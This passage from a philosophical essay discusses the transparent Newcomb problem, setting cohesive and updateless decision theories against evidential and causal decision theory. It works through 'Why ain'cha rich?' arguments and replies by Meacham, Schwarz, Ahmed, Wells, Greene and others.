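The sum runs over all possible worlds w, where iu(w) is the value of w according to the agent's initial utilities and ic(w : S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S. The colon stands for either evidential or causal supposition, depending on the version of the theory. In the evidential version, ic(w : S) is the ordinary conditional probability of w given S. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to the problem she faces. She needn't have made a plan beforehand or known that the problem was coming.

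Suppose her initial credences treat the predictor as 99% accurate, and that nothing else in her life depends on how she would act here. Under Meacham's fill rule and his stingy predictor, the evidential version gives these values:

| Policy | Cohesive expected value |
|---|---|
| One-box whatever she sees | $990,000 |
| Two-box whatever she sees | $11,000 |
| One-box on full, two-box on empty | $1,000 |

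She therefore one-boxes even in front of an empty box, though under Yudkowsky and Soares's fill rule she would two-box there.

The evidential version of cohesive decision theory is in effect what MacDermott and colleagues call updateless EDT, since Meacham's formula evaluates strategies rather than acts and uses initial rather than current credences. Unlike UDT as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* presents it, the cohesive theory doesn't need an account of what would follow if a fixed procedure had a different output.

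In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski argues against the view that EDT and UDT answer different questions, EDT about the best act and UDT about the best policy. Evidentialists might use this view to reconcile the two theories. Demski thinks a decision problem should specify what happens to an agent who uses a given decision procedure, including how often that agent sees each thing it might see. One can then compare procedures by their average winnings, and one-boxing wins more on average. He adds that a single agent's decisions should serve a common purpose, and that good advice shouldn't bring them into conflict. An evidentialist's decisions do conflict in this way, because before looking she would pay to prevent the choice she will make afterwards. But someone who thinks that rational choice concerns only the options still open can accept all of this and deny that an agent facing a full box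 should follow the procedure with the best average.

### Objections to the cohesive theory

Several people asked Meacham why anyone should do what seemed reasonable according to her initial credences when she now knows more. He replies that what she has learned still affects what cohesive decision theory prescribes. A strategy assigns acts to decision problems, and her current credences partly define the problem, so a strategy can assign one act to someone who sees a full box and another to someone who sees an empty one. Her initial credences are used only to rank the strategies. He says that critics who insist that the reasonable act is the one with the highest expected utility by current credences are assuming the standard theory. His argument for the cohesive theory is that it is justified to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

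That is a weak defence in the transparent problem, because Meacham himself lists one-boxing there among the theory's counterintuitive consequences. Either verdict is counterintuitive in some way, since a theory that recommends two-boxing makes its followers predictably poor, and one-boxing means leaving $1,000 behind when the million is in plain view.

The appeal to binding doesn't remove the second difficulty. Schwarz points out that a person who has bound herself doesn't decide anything when the time comes, but carries out her plan like an automaton. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a rational agent could end up one-boxing this way, but he denies that anyone could rationally decide to one-box. A cohesive decision theorist who hasn't bound herself does have to decide. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that verdicts like one-boxing are easier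 to accept as cooperation with one's past self than as decision theory. This may explain their appeal, but a person who cares only about money has no obvious reason to cooperate with a past self who can no longer reward her.

It is also unclear which credences the formula should use. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first credences a person actually had. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, and mentions the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation as another possibility. In the transparent problem, a woman born knowing what is in the boxes should take both if the formula uses her actual first credences, but she may have to one-box if it uses her ur-priors, since they exclude that knowledge.

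Greene thinks ur-priors are especially a problem for the causal version. A policy of one-boxing can cause the predictor to fill the box only if the prediction has not yet been made. With these prizes and a nearly perfect predictor, the causal version recommends one-boxing only if the ur-priors assign a probability of at least about 0.001 to being located before the prediction. Greene doubts that a person with no evidence could have a definite credence about where she is in time. The evidential version avoids this problem because a policy can be evidence about a past prediction. Greene rejects that version because he thinks it would recommend not smoking even if smoking were harmless and a hidden condition caused both smoking and cancer.

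UDT has the same difficulty about where its prior probabilities come from. Demski, who favours UDT, considers this a real disadvantage, because EDT needs only the credences a person has when she chooses. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that people revise their priors when they become aware of possibilities they had never conceived of, and then follow the policy that the revised priors rank highest. Seeing that a box is full wouldn't count as such a discovery, so this proposal doesn't change the verdict in the transparent problem.

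Meacham admits another odd result. An alcoholic enjoys her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. EDT recommends staying at home. The cohesive theory ranks strategies on the supposition that she follows them, and going to the bar without drinking ranks above staying at home. It therefore recommends going, even though she will probably drink.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz uses a scenario he calls Newcomb's Revenge to reject one defense of one-boxing and of theories like Meacham's. The defense is that one-boxers do better over a lifetime, because they do better in Newcomb problems and their disposition seems to make no difference elsewhere. In Newcomb's Revenge, a person again faces an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A demon has tried to work out what she would do in the original Newcomb problem. It has put $1 million in the opaque box if it concluded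 that she would two-box there, and nothing if it concluded that she would one-box.

Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Doing so gives $1,000 to people disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem and $1,001,000 to people disposed to two-box in it. Schwarz sees no reason to think that a person is more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor than the demon, so he denies that one-boxers do better overall. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) makes the general point that for almost any pair of decision theories, each does better on average in some cases.

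A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that people in everyday life often trust those they expect to deserve it, much as Newcomb's predictor does, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz wondered whether this oversimplifies what people want. Real people also care about integrity and their reputations, so keeping faith with someone who trusted them need not go against their interests, whereas leaving the thousand does.

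The scenario can be adapted so that the demon rewards anyone who would take the thousand on seeing a full box in the transparent problem. Followers of EDT then get $1,001,000, while people who would leave the thousand get $1,000. The demon pays people for what they would do in a different situation, and one might call this unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares's fill rule does the same, since an evidentialist who finds the box empty does so because of what she would do if it were full.

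Newcomb's Revenge doesn't answer Meacham's complaint against EDT, however. An evidentialist who knows that she is about to face the transparent problem still expects to end up poor and still ranks another policy above her own, regardless of any demons she will never meet.

If the predictor and the demon are both perfect, a disposition to one-box gains a cohesive decision theorist $999,000 in the transparent problem and costs her $1,000,000 in its Revenge. Leaving other problems aside, she one-boxes only if her initial credences made the transparent problem at least about 1.001 times as likely as its Revenge. When she sees the full box, she knows which problem she is in, but under her theory that knowledge doesn't change how she ranks strategies. If her initial credences favoured the Revenge, she takes both boxes, as an evidentialist would.

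## Replies in defence of evidential decision theory

Cohesive decision theory avoids ending up poorer by rejecting EDT's verdict that one should take both boxes. Evidentialists who keep the verdict usually dispute the comparison of wealth. They argue that people willing to leave the thousand end up richer because they found a million in front of them, which is not evidence about who chose better.

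### Who faces the same choice

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, argues along these lines in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Erica, the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, agrees with him and so rejects the comparison with Fred. She says that people face the same choice only if they have the same options, desires and evidence, and assign the same probabilities, including the probability of each state of the world given each act. Her evidence differed from Fred's because she knew that her left cup was empty, while he knew that his was full.

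To see how much this changes, suppose the cup predictor is right 90% of the time. Compare people who take only the left cup whatever they see with people who always take both:

| Players compared | Average from the left cup only | Average from both cups |
|---|---|---|
| All players | $90 | $20 |
| Players who see $100 in the left cup | $100 | $110 |
| Players who see an empty left cup | $0 | $10 |

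On average, players who take only the left cup make much more than players who take both, which is the basis of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. But among players who saw the same thing, those who take both cups make $10 more. In the opaque problem, nobody sees inside the box, so all the players belong to one group, and one-boxers still make far more. A defender of EDT can therefore use the argument against causal decision theory in the opaque problem without having to accept it against EDT in the transparent one.

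Schwarz thinks this is too convenient. He says Ahmed holds that how followers fare counts against a decision theory only if they do foreseeably worse, where "foreseeably" means on the evidence they have when they choose. If you see an empty box, a million isn't a foreseeable outcome of anything you could do. Schwarz grants that EDT never does foreseeably worse in this sense, but he says that is only because the test calculates expected payoffs exactly as EDT does. Erica more or less admits this when she says that, among people with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, she will always do at least as well on average as anyone else. EDT can't fail this test, so passing it is poor evidence for EDT.

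The reply still has some substance, because causalists share the motive for its demand for equal evidence: someone who wins by knowing more than you isn't necessarily more rational than you. But causalists dispute whether equal evidence is enough.

### Whether the reply also frees causalists

Schwarz wants to sort people by everything relevant that is outside their control, including the contents of an opaque box. Two-boxers then get $1,000 more than one-boxers in every group. Ahmed objects that nobody can justify this way of sorting without assuming CDT. Schwarz agrees, but says that Ahmed's way of sorting has the same problem, as does any method used by supporters of FDT. He concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

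In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells illustrates the causalist demand with a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts a million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. A blue-eyed person who takes one box every month gets rich, and a green-eyed person who takes both stays poor, but nobody would infer that the blue-eyed person chooses well. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan, it likewise favours people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have. An evidentialist can reply that in Bluecomb she already knows her eye colour, so her choice gives her no evidence about it and EDT recommends two-boxing. In the opaque problem she doesn't know what the scan found, and her choice is evidence about it.

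By Wells's standard, the transparent problem does not count against EDT either. He considers a version like the blindfold case, where people can pay a fee to choose without looking. Those who look and still one-box end up richer than evidentialists, who pay the fee. Wells attributes the one-boxers' success to how often they are offered a million, so he says it is no argument against EDT.

Gallow's Chloe also asks for equal opportunities at first, but she finds them hard to define. She proposes comparing what she earns by two-boxing with what a one-boxer would earn facing the same boxes. Erica tests this on a two-door game in which an 80% accurate predictor has put $100 behind whichever door it expects the player not to open. Whichever door Chloe opens, she expects $20 and thinks the other would have paid $80, so both choices are irrational by her own test.

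After more attempts, Chloe gives up on equalising opportunities and judges people by the wealth their choices create. Whatever the boxes contain, one-boxing forgoes $1,000 that two-boxing would collect. By this standard, Fred chooses badly in the transparent problem and evidentialists choose well, though evidentialists still choose badly in the opaque one. But Chloe must then say that the richer player can be the worse chooser. In another game, she gets $10 on average and Erica is certain to get $20, yet Chloe still thinks that she chose better than Erica, because Erica forwent more of the money available to her.

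Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the causalist defence more directly. He adapts a thought experiment from the free will debate, in which Harry Frankfurt imagined someone standing ready to interfere if a person is about to make the wrong choice. In Ahmed's version, Jones can press button O, which pays $1,000, or button M, which by itself pays nothing. If a chip in his brain detects a pattern that always occurs shortly before anyone chooses M, a man called Black adds $1 million to the payout of both buttons. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones did have an opportunity to get the million, because he could have pressed M and Black had made sure that nobody could press M without getting it.

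The conclusion depends on the claim that people in Frankfurt's cases really lose the opportunity to act otherwise, which a causalist can deny. The argument is also risky for evidentialists, because if they said that a person facing an empty box never had a chance at the million, opponents might use similar reasoning against them. Ahmed's reply about the transparent problem is safer because it rests on differences in evidence.

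### Wells's case with equal opportunities

Wells thinks that followers of EDT do worse even when everyone has the same opportunities. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. A person can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying doesn't change what is inside.

After the coin toss, a predictor works out whether the person will pay and sets a light:

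- If the box has the cheque and the predictor expects the person to take it for free, the light goes on.
- If the box has the invoice and the predictor expects the person to pay, the light stays off.
- In the other two cases, a second fair coin decides.

The person may look at the light at no cost, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking. Suppose an evidentialist thinks the predictor is perfect. EDT assigns these values to her options, leaving out the fee:

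| What she knows | Paying $3,000 for the box | Taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, the evidentialist's paying is evidence that the predictor expected her to pay, in which case the box must contain the cheque. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice. If the light is off, taking the box for free means it certainly contains the invoice, while paying leaves a one-in-three chance of the cheque. So she will pay $3,000 whether the light is on or off. She knows this before looking and wants to prevent it, so she pays the $2,000 fee and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free in either case and gains $1,000 on average.

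The transparent problem has the same structure, because information that costs nothing leads the evidentialist to a choice she hoped not to make. But here a fair coin decides who gets the money before the predictor does anything, so the evidentialist can't blame her losses on being offered less.

The evidentialist could still appeal to Erica's test. When she and the causalist decide whether to look, the evidentialist expects to lose $2,000 by looking and the causalist expects to gain $1,000. Their probabilities differ, so by that test their choices differ. This seems a weak defence against me-too objections from causalists, since the probabilities differ only because each expects to follow her own theory later.

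Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He argues that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which his claim about EDT is true. According to Ahmed, Wells's example can be turned into four problems, and in each one evidentialists do at least as well as causalists, though they typically have better opportunities. Ahmed also presents a case where causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up worse off.

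### Success across problems

Greene rejects sorting people by what they have seen. He agrees that evidentialists get rich in the opaque problem, but denies that this vindicates EDT, because their success doesn't generalise to a world full of transparent problems, where they end up as poor as causalists. He thinks that among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should be the most rational.

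Greene excludes comparisons in which rewards depend on which decision theory a person holds, just as we wouldn't judge a flu treatment by a trial in which someone poisoned the patients who received it. This rules out a counterexample from Schwarz, who imagines a dinner where people with a record of endorsing CDT get a five-star menu and those who endorse EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The transparent problem isn't excluded, since its predictor responds only to what people would do.

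An evidentialist can answer that Greene counts too little as luck. He starts his comparison before the prediction, when a person could first adopt a decision theory, so he counts the contents of the box as a result of her theory. By the time she chooses, however, the contents are part of her situation. Greene's test is good for deciding which theory to adopt before meeting the predictor. The question that divided Meacham from his critics is whether it is also good for deciding what to do in front of a full box.

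### Arntzenius's baseball bets

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) tried to use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against evidentialists, with a case where causalists seem to get richer. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, a person must bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet.

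EDT recommends the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. If she follows EDT, then over ten typical games she loses $1 nine times and wins $2 once, for a net loss of $7. CDT seems to recommend the Yankees every time, since the announcement alone is no evidence about which team will win. If she follows CDT, she wins $1 nine times and loses $2 once, for a net gain of $7.

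Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backward causation. They also argue that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts.

The set-up is hard to apply to a person who bets on the Red Sox if she hears that she will win and on the Yankees if she hears that she will lose. If the Yankees are going to win the game, either prediction will turn out false. She resembles the contrary person in the transparent problem, who makes every prediction of her choice false. But the transparent problem doesn't need an infallible predictor, and its fill rule can avoid or exclude contrary people. Evidentialists therefore gain little by calling the transparent problem incoherent.

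The objection about averaging carries over to the transparent problem. Wells explains it by separating what the bettor knows before the announcement from what she knows after it. EDT favours the Yankees before the announcement and the Red Sox after it, but people who then bet on the Red Sox do better than others who heard the same announcement. Evidentialists look foolish only if we combine their choices from after the announcement with the averages from before it. The critic does the same in the transparent problem by combining the choice from after the person looks with the average from before.

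Wells also shows that reflective causalists wouldn't reliably win the $7. A causalist who hears that she will lose should bet on the Yankees only if she thinks they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. But if she knows that her bet will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she should expect them to lose. So she can't count on always betting on them. She would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, as an evidentialist would.

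The example therefore fails as an argument for CDT, but EDT's other critics can still draw on it. A person who bets on the Yankees whatever she hears still gains $7 over ten games, and an evidentialist who knows the rules in advance would rather be that person. Sorting bettors by what they have heard doesn't remove this preference, just as sorting people in the transparent Newcomb problem by what they see doesn't remove an evidentialist's wish that she would leave the thousand.

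### The chooser who might be a simulation

Another defence is that someone who sees a full box may not know that the million is there. In Gary Drescher's version of the problem, the predictor relies on a simulation of someone seeing a full box. If the simulation is good enough to have experiences like yours, you might be the simulated person, and your choice would then determine whether the real box gets the million.

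Let s be your credence that you are the simulation, and suppose for now that it is the same whichever act you consider. Suppose also that you care only about the real person's money, that the real person will choose as you do in front of a full box, and that the real person would take both boxes if the big one were empty. The expected values are these:

- One-boxing: $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: s × $1,000 + (1 − s) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − s × $1,000,000

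One-boxing is better if s, the probability that you are the simulation, is greater than 0.001. If you are real, one-boxing costs you $1,000, but if you are the simulation, it saves the real person from finding an empty box.

Keeping s fixed understates the argument for an evidentialist. If the simulation is perfectly accurate, a real person who would take both boxes never sees a full box. Anyone who sees a full box and takes both must therefore be simulated. Conditional on two-boxing, then, the evidentialist's credence that she is simulated should be 1, and two-boxing is worth only $1,000.

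The reply depends heavily on how the predictor works. The predictor in Gallow's dialogue uses brain scans, psychological tests and social media accounts, which gives contestants little reason to think they are simulated. The reply also requires the simulated person to care about somebody else's bank balance. If she cares only about the money in front of her, she takes both boxes.

This reply helps CDT just as much. A simulated person's choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, so a causalist with the same s also leaves the thousand, in both the transparent and the opaque problem. An evidentialist who relies on possibly being a simulation can avoid ending up poor in the transparent problem, but she can no longer use the opaque problem to argue for EDT over CDT, because both theories then recommend one-boxing in it.

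### Accepting the verdict

An evidentialist can also simply accept, as Erica does about Fred, that leaving the thousand gains nothing once the million is in view.

The difficulty is that the evidentialist can foresee her change of mind. Arntzenius argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that merely learning more will reverse her preferences. In his example, the small box holds $1, the big box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is 90% accurate. Before looking, Mary values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2. After looking, she will value two-boxing $1 more than one-boxing, whatever she sees. Arntzenius compares her later self to a friend who shares her values and starting beliefs but knows more, and says she should surely take such a friend's advice.

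The reversal comes from EDT's use of conditional probabilities. If Mary's credence that the big box is full is c, she expects that after looking she will value one-boxing at 10c dollars on average and two-boxing at 10c + 1 dollars. She now values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2. The first would require c to be 0.9 and the second would require it to be 0.1, so no single credence gives both. A causalist avoids the reversal because CDT uses the same c for both acts.

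Mary can give this friend the same answer that evidentialists give the friend who helped fill the boxes, which is that one-boxing is a much better bet given what Mary knows before looking.

So an evidentialist who accepts the verdict can still recommend one-boxing in the opaque problem, and point out that one-boxers do far better there than two-boxers with the same evidence. She can't claim that whoever predictably ends up richer chose better, because she thinks that people who leave the thousand in front of a full box choose badly. She also has to accept Wells's calculation that, with a 90% accurate predictor that foresees her choice, she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 to keep the big box closed until she has chosen.
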